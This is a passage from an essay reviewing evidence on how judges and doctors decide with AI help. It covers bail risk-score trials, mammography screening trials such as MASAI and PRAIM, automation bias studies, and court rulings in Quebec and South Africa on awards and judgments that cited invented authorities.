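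The judges in this city generally made up their minds before the hearing, using a written report that contained the score, the charges and notes from a pretrial officer. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked the defendant nothing. The hearing made a human judge visible, but it came too late to give the defendant what Fuller thought essential, a chance to persuade the judge. It also came too late to inform the decision, so any advantage the better judges had came mostly from reading the report well.

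### What changes when judges receive advice

The studies above compare judges with a tool, while the randomized trial in Dane County shows how the same judges ruled with and without a tool's advice. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results for cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two more years of follow-up. The bail judges, whom the county calls commissioners, moved modestly toward the tool's recommendations. Among defendants who scored five out of six for new crime, judges gave a signature bond to 45% when they had the tool's printout and 58% when they did not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

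None of the outcomes the county hoped to improve changed significantly. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it. The groups were also similar in missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data from 1,891 of these cases to test whether the printout made rulings more accurate. They found no significant change in unnecessary cash bail or in signature bonds for people who then misbehaved. They couldn't observe how defendants given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, but random assignment let them estimate the change in unnecessary cash bail anyway. Suppose 80 of every 100 defendants would behave well on a signature bond. Because cases were assigned randomly, that share should be the same with and without the printout. If judges give signature bonds to 60 of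 those 80 without the printout and to 63 with it, unnecessary cash bail falls from 20 to 17. Researchers can observe the increase from 60 to 63, so they can calculate the fall of three without knowing that the total is 80.

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. The PSA may have been poor at distinguishing between defendants in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Bail may also have had little effect on behavior. They estimate that requiring cash instead of a signature bond would prevent misbehavior by only about 5% of defendants and make no difference to whether the rest misbehaved.

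The second explanation points to a limit of risk scores in general. In *Triage Score*, Imai and colleagues classify defendants by what they would do under each ruling:

| | No new arrest with cash bail | New arrest with cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| **No new arrest if released without it** | Safe | Backlash |
| **New arrest if released without it** | Preventable | Hopeless |

A risk score estimates only what happens if the judge releases someone without cash bail, so it doesn't distinguish among the people in the bottom row. But cash bail prevents a crime only in the "preventable" cases. If these are rare, even a perfect risk score would do little to help a judge prevent crime, although it could still show which people don't need cash bail.

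The trial in Utah, with 9,855 cases, used the same scores. The figures below combine its results with the interim data from Dane County:

| | Dane County, no score shown | Dane County, score shown | Utah, no score shown | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends release without cash bail | 63.5% | 64.7% | 66.0% | 64.1% |
| Judge releases without cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% | 18.3% | 23.6% |
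| Judge and tool agree | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |

The tool recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of cases in both Dane County and Utah. It was stricter than the judge in Dane County and far more lenient than the judges in Utah. Seeing the score raised judges' agreement with the tool by about six percentage points in each place. In Dane County, seeing the score changed which defendants had to pay cash bail but hardly changed how many did, while in Utah it made judges more lenient.

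Whether the Utah judges decided better with the score depends on how harmful cash bail is in itself. Imai and colleagues found that the case for showing the score grows stronger as one considers cash bail more harmful. Someone who thinks cash bail does defendants little harm could reach a different conclusion from the same data.

### Why judges follow advice, and why they don't

Advice can have a larger effect when the ruling could go either way. In Kentucky, some bail judges received a recommendation in certain cases and not in others. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient rulings by 30–40% in borderline cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that the recommendation mattered even when the prediction behind it stayed the same. The judges had learned nothing new about the defendant, so better information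 cannot explain the change. Albright suggests that the recommendation instead gives judges some protection from blame if someone they release on the tool's advice commits a crime.

Elections also affect how closely judges follow advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking reelection were much more likely to accept a recommendation to detain just before the vote, and that their rulings returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, so the judges seem to have followed the tool to protect themselves rather than because they had found a better way to use it.

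Other field studies found somewhat more encouraging results, but their evidence is weaker. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants after it adopted the PSA, without an increase in missed court dates or new charges. But the county also changed other policies, which may have produced the result. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an analysis of 22 studies in which risk tools were associated with small reductions in both incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

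Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have had modest effects at most, and that judges often override them. They found no sign that judges rely too much on the tools, and in Virginia, where a tool recommends which offenders could avoid prison, its influence on sentences fell over time. This is good evidence that judges still make the decisions, and that defendants in these courts are generally right to believe a human ruled on their case.

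It is much weaker evidence that the judge's involvement helps. In Virginia, judges tended to depart from the tool in favor of young or employed defendants, which might reflect mercy or useful knowledge. But they also gave Black defendants longer sentences than expected from the tool's advice, which may reflect bias. Someone who thinks defendants are owed a human judge can accept some bad overrides. The findings from the mid-Atlantic city are a serious problem for someone who would keep the judge only to improve the results, and the Dane County trial gives little reason to think that adding the PSA to a judge's file solves it.

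These findings come from a few tools, almost all in the United States. Better tools, or judges with more training in using them, might produce different results.

### Language models and rulings on the law

Research on bail is also a poor guide to software that reads the parties' arguments and drafts a ruling. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A woman had suffered serious injuries in a car her friend was driving, and the court had set her damages for pain and similar losses at $750,000. The judges had to decide whether to apply Kansas law, which would cap those damages at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which would not.

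The experimenters told some participants to imagine that they sat in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. They told others to imagine that they sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took that state to be the one where both friends lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which friend seemed more sympathetic.

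The human judges reached the legally correct result 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached it every time. Sympathy had no clear effect on the judges or GPT-5. In Posner and Saran's earlier experiment in *Judge AI*, which used a war crimes case, sympathy did influence judges, while GPT-4o ruled much as law students did.

Posner and Saran don't conclude that the models were better judges. South Dakota's test leaves room for discretion, so a judge who departed from the expected answer may have used that discretion properly. This defense is less convincing for the Wyoming cases, where the rule was clear. Some legal scholars also argue that judges should sometimes depart from the formal law to avoid an unjust result, and that doing so helps the law develop and keeps public support. That argument would be easier to accept if the judges' departures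 had followed some visible idea of justice, but their rulings looked rather random.

Skill at applying a legal rule also differs from skill at predicting behavior. When Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an older language model, the facts that go into the PSA, it recommended more unnecessary cash bail than the Dane County judge imposed. They did not give it the police affidavit that the judge had, and current models are much stronger.

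Posner and Saran compared models with judges who worked without them, so their results don't show how a judge would rule after reading a model's draft. The bail research suggests caution, because good advice doesn't help a judge who rejects it in the wrong cases. But judges may reject drafts less often than scores, because rejecting a draft means answering its reasons and writing something else. Rulings on the law are also harder to check than bail decisions, because no later event, such as a missed court date, shows that a ruling was wrong. A court could give its judges drafts in a random half of cases, as Dane County did with the PSA, but it would need something like Volokh's panel of experts to grade the rulings.

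## Whether doctors decide better with AI reading the image

Researchers can check a mammogram reading more fully than a bail ruling. When a radiologist suspects cancer, further tests usually show whether she was right. When she misses a tumor, it often causes symptoms within a year or two, and doctors then diagnose it as an interval cancer, one found between screening rounds. Some interval cancers were invisible on the earlier image, but a screening program that misses more tumors will usually have more interval cancers. Breast screening has also produced some of the largest trials of AI in medicine.

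### Who still looks at the image

In Europe two radiologists normally interpret each screening mammogram, as MedTech Dive notes, while in the United States one usually does. A claim that AI can replace a radiologist may therefore mean that one person looks at the image instead of two, or that nobody does. Software can enter the process in four main ways:

| Use of AI | What the software does | Who still looks at the image |
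|---|---|---|
| Marking | Highlights suspicious spots | Everyone who would have looked without it |
| Second reading | Takes the place of one of two radiologists | One radiologist, and more if either reading raises a suspicion |
| Sorting by risk | Gives each image a score, which determines how many radiologists read it | Usually one radiologist for low scores and two for high ones |
| Reading alone | Reports some images as normal | Nobody for those images, and at least one radiologist for the rest |

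Programs can combine these uses, for example by having the software both sort and mark images. Some keep both radiologists and add the software as a third reader, which may find more cancers but does not save the radiologists any readings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* examines this arrangement.

### The first mammography software

Marking suspicious areas is the oldest use of AI in reading medical images. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms in 1998, and within a decade most American clinics had one. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015), by Constance Lehman and colleagues, compared radiologists' accuracy on about 496,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it.

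Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations both with and without the software. Their sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without it. Among radiologists who had worked both ways, sensitivity was significantly lower when they used the software. Insurers had been paying extra for its use, although it had no measurable benefit for patients.

Vara, a Berlin company that sells newer mammography software, blames the early systems' many false alarms. Software that learns from large collections of images has since improved on those systems. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a test in which one such program raised radiologists' sensitivity from 83% to 86% without slowing them down. Specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose from 77% to 79%. But these were test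 readings, and the older software had also looked promising before clinics adopted it.

### Removing the second reader in Sweden

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women in 2021 and 2022 to AI-supported screening or to the usual two radiologists. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

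Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. For 1,000 women, that is about 1,120 readings instead of 2,000. The reduction came from removing the second reader, and a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. Jessie Gommers, who led the final analysis, stressed that the method needs at least one radiologist, ecancer reported. The method would not reduce readings in an American clinic that already has only one reader.

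Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, followed the women for two years. The table combines their results with the detection rates from an earlier analysis of the trial:

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
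| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference could easily be chance, because the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial does not establish that AI caused the reduction, although ecancer reported that it had. The researchers set out to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse than two radiologists, and the result only just meets that standard.

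The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it is easy to misread. If *S* is the number of cancers found at screening and *I* the number of interval cancers, then

Sensitivity = *S* / (*S* + *I*)

Sensitivity rises when interval cancers fall, but also when screening finds more cancers and interval cancers stay the same. In MASAI, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Doctors might have found some of them at the next screening, when they were larger, and others might never have harmed the woman. Finding a harmless cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment.

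The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks overdiagnosis is unlikely to explain the result, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumors that had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is reassuring, though some small invasive tumors grow too slowly to cause harm. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more dangerous kinds. For example, 38 were larger than two centimeters, compared with 48 in the other group. The trial does not show whether fewer women will die.

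Even with these doubts, it is hard to argue from MASAI that having a second radiologist read every examination gives better results. One radiologist using the software, with a second reading only the riskiest tenth or so of examinations, did at least as well as two radiologists reading all of them.

### Two readers and a safety net in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites in Germany. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with Vara's AI software. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of them used it.

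The software tagged the 57% of examinations that looked clearly normal. It also had a safety net for the 1.5% that looked most suspicious. A radiologist first read each of these without help. If she judged it normal, an alert showed her the suspicious region and prompted her to reconsider.

Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests with AI and 38.3 without it. About 60% of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so, so overdiagnosis is again possible.

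These figures depend heavily on a statistical adjustment. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged as normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, so the two groups were not alike. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and the recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 compared with 38.4. The researchers corrected for this difference in several other ways and got similar results. Still, Vara paid for the study and employs some of its authors, and MASAI is better evidence because it used random assignment.

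PRAIM is more useful for a different question, which is what happened when the radiologists and the software disagreed. Its counts for the AI group allow a comparison:

| Why doctors recalled the woman | Women recalled | Cancers found | Women recalled without cancer, per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reason | 11,603 | 1,679 | 6 |
| A radiologist was suspicious of an examination tagged as normal | 1,905 | 20 | 94 |
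| A radiologist saw nothing, then accepted an alert | 541 | 204 | 1.7 |

More than a third of the women recalled after a radiologist accepted the software's correction had cancer, compared with about one in a hundred of those recalled after a radiologist overruled its "normal" tag. Overruling the tag therefore did more good than harm only if a missed cancer is at least 94 times as bad as an unnecessary recall.

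Reading the examinations tagged as normal also took roughly 170 hours per cancer found, if both radiologists spent the average of 39 seconds on each one. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read those examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

Radiologists rejected about half of the alerts they saw, and nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts pointed to a real cancer. The second radiologist might also have caught some of the 204 cancers without an alert.

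### How doctors use advice

The safety net required radiologists to commit to their own reading before they saw the software's result. Experiments suggest that this order matters, because doctors who see a machine's answer first often use it badly.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz asked professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays. The radiologists estimated the probability of various diseases with the patient's history, an AI prediction, both or neither. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average, while seeing the patient's history did. The predictions improved their accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. The radiologists also took slightly longer when they saw the AI's predictions.

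To see what they did wrong, suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. The software then gives a result that is six times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. If that result is independent of what she has already noticed, she should multiply:

New odds = old odds × strength of the new evidence = (1/4) × 6 = 6/4

That is a 60% chance. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own. A radiologist who treated the result as only about 2.4 times as likely would get 38%. The radiologists also ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. If a radiologist and the software both reacted to the same shadow, the software's result adds less information than the formula implies, and even 60% is too high.

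Because these mistakes are hard to correct, the paper suggests letting the AI decide some cases and radiologists decide the others. Radiologists would rarely see an AI prediction when deciding a case.

Other radiologists have trusted software too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms were. Each mammogram came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had made some of the ratings wrong. The radiologists' accuracy depended on whether the suggestion was right:

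| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is strong evidence of automation bias, and experience only partly protected doctors from it. The experiment made wrong suggestions common, with 12 in the last 40 mammograms. Good software is wrong much less often, so doctors have fewer chances to be misled but also less reason to stay alert.

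Radiologists gave the AI's advice too little weight in Agarwal's experiment and too much in Dratsch's, but the two findings are compatible. In Agarwal's experiment, they gave probabilities on a continuous scale. In Dratsch's, they chose a category, and the easiest choice was to accept the AI's. In both experiments, they failed to tell good advice from bad.

In PRAIM, when no radiologist could see the normal tag, they found cancer in 0.23 per 1,000 of the examinations that the software would have tagged. When at least one could see it, they found cancer in 0.13 per 1,000. Seeing the tag may have made them less attentive. But they recalled a slightly larger share of these women when the tag was visible, and the rates are based on only 25 and 20 cancers, so the difference may be due to chance or to remaining bias from how radiologists chose their viewer.

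### Skill without the software

Doctors may also get worse at working without AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark adenomas on the live video. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that in randomized trials this helped doctors detect more of them.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers that had introduced it in late 2021. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

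A drop of six percentage points in three months is large, and the study cannot prove that AI caused it. The study was not randomized, and the centers did far more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been hurried. With the software on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the earlier rate. A change in patients or workload could explain that at least as well as lost skill.

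A possible loss of skill still matters when hospitals evaluate these systems, because a trial that compares doctors with and without AI over a few months cannot detect a slow decline. The decline would become apparent only when the software failed.

### Doctor and AI compared with AI alone

MASAI and PRAIM compared radiologists with and without AI. Neither had a group in which the software read images alone, so they can't show whether radiologists using the software did better than the software would have done by itself.

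An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, allows that comparison. Between April 2021 and June 2022, two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of the same 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. The researchers could then work out what each combination of readers would have found. Healthcare in Europe gives the numbers of women recalled, which go with these numbers of cancers:

| Who read the mammogram | Women recalled | Cancers found |
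|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 861 | 246 |

AI alone found four fewer cancers than two radiologists did, with about half as many recalls. Adding one radiologist to the AI found 15 more cancers but led to 695 more recalls. That is about 46 recalls for each extra cancer, much higher than the program's average number of recalls per cancer.

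"AI alone" is slightly misleading, however, because the software replaced only the humans who search for suspicious images. Whenever any reader, human or machine, flagged an image as suspicious, radiologists met to decide whether to recall the woman.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software on 115,973 past mammograms from five UK National Health Service screening services and counted the cancers that appeared over the next 39 months. The software caught 54.1% of them, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but it wrongly flagged slightly more healthy women (5.7% compared with 4.8%). The researchers then ran the software at 12 working sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The images there differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold for suspicion. A screening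 service that relied on the old threshold might not have noticed the problem at first.

In Córdoba, Spain, Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues ran the most direct test of leaving doctors out, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. Software labeled low-risk examinations as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. The researchers compared this with ordinary double reading of the same examinations.

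In Córdoba, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000, according to the abstract in cancer.fr's *Dépistage, diagnostic, pronostic*. But recalls rose by 14.8%, which exceeded the limit the researchers had set as acceptable. By contrast, Eisemann and colleagues calculated that leaving normal examinations unread in Germany would have reduced recalls by 15%. A woman can be recalled only if someone reads her images, so the extra recalls in Córdoba must have come from the examinations that radiologists did read. Recalls rose with ordinary mammograms but not with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image from several X-rays.

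Having no radiologist read the easiest images seems to miss few cancers. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian study of 30,724 past tomosynthesis examinations. In that study, sending only high-risk images to a radiologist would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

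### Diagnosis by language models

Like Agarwal's radiologists, doctors who use language models can gain little from an AI that outperforms them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those with access to both GPT-4 and their usual references scored 76%, and those with only the references scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

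A better procedure can recover much of the gain. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the model each diagnosed the case separately, and the model then listed where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians did clearly better with the model, scoring 85% when they saw its opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for those using ordinary references. The model alone scored 90%. This was not statistically different from the combined scores, but there was no sign that adding a clinician made the model's diagnoses more accurate.

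Wrong advice from AI can still mislead doctors, even those trained to use it. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, doctors with such training received suggestions from a language model. For one group, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for half of the cases. That group scored 73%, compared with 85% for doctors who saw suggestions without planted errors.

All these trials used written cases, in which someone has already chosen the relevant facts. A real patient may forget a symptom or be too embarrassed to mention it, and the scores do not measure a doctor's skill at drawing it out. The models tested are also old by now. A doctor is less likely to improve on a better model's answer to a written case, but better models still do not examine the patient.

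Evidence from real clinics favors a design like the German safety net. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, and OpenAI tested a model that ran in the background and alerted clinicians when it detected a possible mistake. The study covered 39,849 visits, and doctors who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Their patients did not report significantly better recovery.

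### Systems that may read without a doctor

For years, regulators have allowed some software to read medical images without a doctor. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and indicates whether a primary care clinic should refer the patient to an eye specialist. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark, the sign that a product meets European safety rules, for software that reports normal chest X-rays on its own.

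Breast screening followed in September 2026, when Vara obtained a CE mark for software that reports clearly normal mammograms. No radiologist reads those images, and at least one radiologist reads each of the rest. Constantin (2026) explains in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the certificate covers only organized screening, not women who already have symptoms. She also points out that the company's main study, PRAIM, tested a different way of working. In PRAIM, two radiologists read every image, and the effect of leaving some unread was only calculated. The Córdoba trial is better evidence for letting software report normal mammograms alone, but it used a different program's procedures and patients.

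Vara says the approval depended on a monitoring system as well as on accuracy. The system tracks each site's equipment, detection rate and recall rate, and returns the site to full human reading if any of them moves outside set limits. This could catch the kind of shift that occurred with Google's software in the NHS. It protects women as a group but not individually, because a single missed cancer does not noticeably change a detection rate.

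A certificate lets a company sell the software but doesn't require screening programs to use it. Germany's binding national guideline required two radiologists during PRAIM. Vara itself said in September that programs would not adopt autonomous reading right away, and MedTech Dive reports that the introduction of autonomous reading will follow each country's guidelines.

England is still testing whether software can replace the second human reader (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026). This is a smaller step, because a person would still look at every image. The £10 million trial, EDITH, launched in November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *Real potential but not a quick fix*, but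 warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

Recent FDA decisions on chest X-rays keep a radiologist involved. In September 2026 the agency cleared DeepHealth software that marks suspected abnormalities (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). In June it had given a "breakthrough" designation to an Aidoc tool that drafts a preliminary report (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced the same status for a similar product in November. The designation speeds up the agency's review but does not permit a company to sell the product.

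Radiologists may find it harder to stay careful when AI drafts the report than when it marks the image. They can sign a complete draft after a glance, and Dratsch's results suggest that many would miss its mistakes.

### Where the doctor's reading adds accuracy

Radiologists add the most when they judge suspicious images. In PRAIM's AI group, at least one reader flagged the examinations of 32,341 women for discussion. Radiologists then discussed them in a conference, and the program recalled 11,603 of the women. If it had recalled everyone who was flagged, the recall rate for the group would have been 12.4% instead of 4.5%. ScreenTrustCAD kept this discussion even when AI alone searched the images. None of these trials tested whether software could do this part as well, so there is no case yet for removing humans from it.

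A doctor also helps when she knows something the software doesn't, such as the patient's history. This matters most outside screening, when a woman comes in with a lump and her doctor knows where it is and how long it has been there. We can learn little about that situation from the trials of healthy women, and Vara's certificate excludes it.

A radiologist's reading adds much less when good software is confident that a screening image is normal. In Germany, radiologists found cancer in only about one in 7,700 such examinations. Those detections mattered to the women who had cancer, but radiologists could spend the same hours reading suspicious images more carefully or seeing patients who are waiting for a diagnosis. A cautious program could keep one radiologist on these images, as Sweden did, and drop the second.

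The order of work also matters. A radiologist who sees the software's answer before forming her own may copy its errors. If she does, the hospital loses the independent second opinion it is paying for.

Vara's safeguard also depends on keeping enough skilled radiologists. If a site's results drift, its radiologists have to start reading every mammogram again, perhaps after years of leaving most of the normal ones to the software. A program that had cut its staff to match the lighter workload would have too few radiologists, and those who remained might be out of practice at recognizing a normal breast.

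## When a human who uses AI no longer decides

A radiologist can sign a machine's draft report after only a glance, and a judge can do the same with a draft ruling, so a signature doesn't show that either of them decided anything. If a judge only signs, a defendant who is owed a human decision-maker hasn't had one, and nobody has checked the software's work. Judges and doctors can accept a great deal of help and still decide for themselves, so the problem is to find where help becomes delegation.

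### What judges may leave to clerks and assistants

Courts faced this problem long before AI, because judges have rarely done all their own work. Many American judges have law clerks, often recent graduates, who research the law and write first drafts of opinions. Few people object, because they assume the judge has considered the case and adopts the draft only if she agrees with it.

In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court applied a similar rule to a government official. The Secretary of Agriculture had fixed the rates that market agencies could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. An examiner had taken the testimony, and the agencies alleged that the Secretary had signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence or their arguments. The law required a full hearing, and the Court held that "the one who decides must hear". The Secretary did not have to attend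 the hearing, and his staff could collect, sift and analyze the evidence, but he had to consider it himself before deciding. He could not fully delegate this duty, according to LexPlug's case brief.

South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal dealt with drafts more directly in *Total Support Management v Diversified Health Systems* (2002). Peter Reynolds, a senior attorney, had arbitrated a dispute over the sale of a business. The parties had agreed that he could have an assistant, and the assistant, Dario Milo, wrote the first draft of the award. When the losing side learned this from the fee schedules, it claimed that the award was really Milo's.

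The court said the question was whether the arbitrator had "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues", and found that he had. Reynolds had discussed the merits with Milo throughout and had told him the result he intended before Milo began to write. Reynolds then spent 15 hours considering and reworking the draft. The challenge failed partly because the fee schedules that had prompted it recorded those hours.

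Milo, now a partner at the law firm Webber Wentzel, recalls the case in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (2026) and applies the same question to arbitrators who use AI. The comparison is useful, but a judge who uses a language model can easily skip the two steps that saved Reynolds's award. She can give the model both sides' submissions and ask for a ruling before she has formed any view, then sign the draft a minute later. She also has no equivalent of Milo, a second person who knows what the decision-maker did and could testify about it.

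### An award with invented sources

In April 2026 the Superior Court of Quebec annulled an arbitration award because it concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority to AI (*Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec*, 2026). A residential care provider had claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health body. Its contract allowed 90 days to give notice of a dispute, but its association gave notice almost three years after the health body's final refusal. The arbitrator heard the parties for half a day and dismissed the claim as too late. He cited an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award, none of which existed.

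The health body argued that the court needed expert evidence to find that the arbitrator had used AI. The judge, Martin Sheehan, replied that a civil case requires proof only on the balance of probabilities. Every legal authority behind the arbitrator's own reasoning was invented, so Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had handed over his decision-making power and failed to review the result.

The invented sources show that nobody checked them, but not who chose the outcome. The arbitrator might have made up his mind at the hearing and then asked the software for authorities to support it. Sheehan's partial answer was that the parties had chosen this arbitrator and were entitled to reasons he had worked out himself. He quoted the Quebec Court of Appeal's observation that people often discover a first impression is wrong when they try to justify it in writing. If the arbitrator had looked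 for the cases himself and failed to find them, he might have changed his mind.

The result may still have been legally correct. Sheehan rejected a separate argument that the 90-day limit was unlawful, since the Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice period in a construction contract. He still ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator, who could dismiss the claim again. That order makes more sense if the parties were entitled to the judgment of the person they chose. If only the result mattered, repeating the arbitration might be a waste of money.

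Sheehan did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. The Canadian law firm BLG explains in *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) that a wrong reference or the use of AI as a drafting tool will not automatically void an award. A court has to consider how serious the lapse was and whether it affected the decision. Sheehan also distinguished earlier cases about Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that Canadian immigration officers use to view applications. In those cases, courts had upheld the immigration decisions because the evidence showed that an officer had made them.

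### A South African judgment with 11 discrepancies

Three months later, judges in Johannesburg considered similar evidence but did not find that anyone had used AI. In *FJL v TGO* (2026), a divorced father wanted to move his two children to a cheaper school. An acting judge, a lawyer temporarily serving on the bench, ordered that the children stay where they were and, in a second ruling, that this order take effect while the father tried to appeal. The father challenged the second ruling, and shortly before the hearing his lawyers submitted a list of discrepancies in it.

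Justice Ingrid Opperman refers to 11 discrepancies, although the table in her judgment lists 12. Some real cases had the wrong citations, and some quotations joined passages from different judgments. One case that appeared in five paragraphs of the ruling, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", did not exist. Both sides' lawyers accepted that the mother's counsel had not supplied the incorrect references.

Opperman thought AI was the most plausible explanation, certainly for the invented case. She made no finding, because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to explain himself and she considered it improper to question him in private. But she wrote that if she could have concluded that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have held that this infringed the father's constitutional right to a fair public hearing before a court. She reasoned that a judgment must reflect the judge's own considered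 view, and that if a machine decides a person's case, a court has not heard that person.

Her statement does not bind other courts, since the result did not depend on it. The other two judges dismissed the appeal without discussing AI. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* describes her as the first South African judge, as far as the firm could establish, to say that adjudication by machine would be unconstitutional.

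Opperman considered the acting judge's second ruling afresh, using real authorities, rather than sending the case back. She agreed that the children should stay at their school for now. This gave the father a human decision without months of delay in the middle of a school year.

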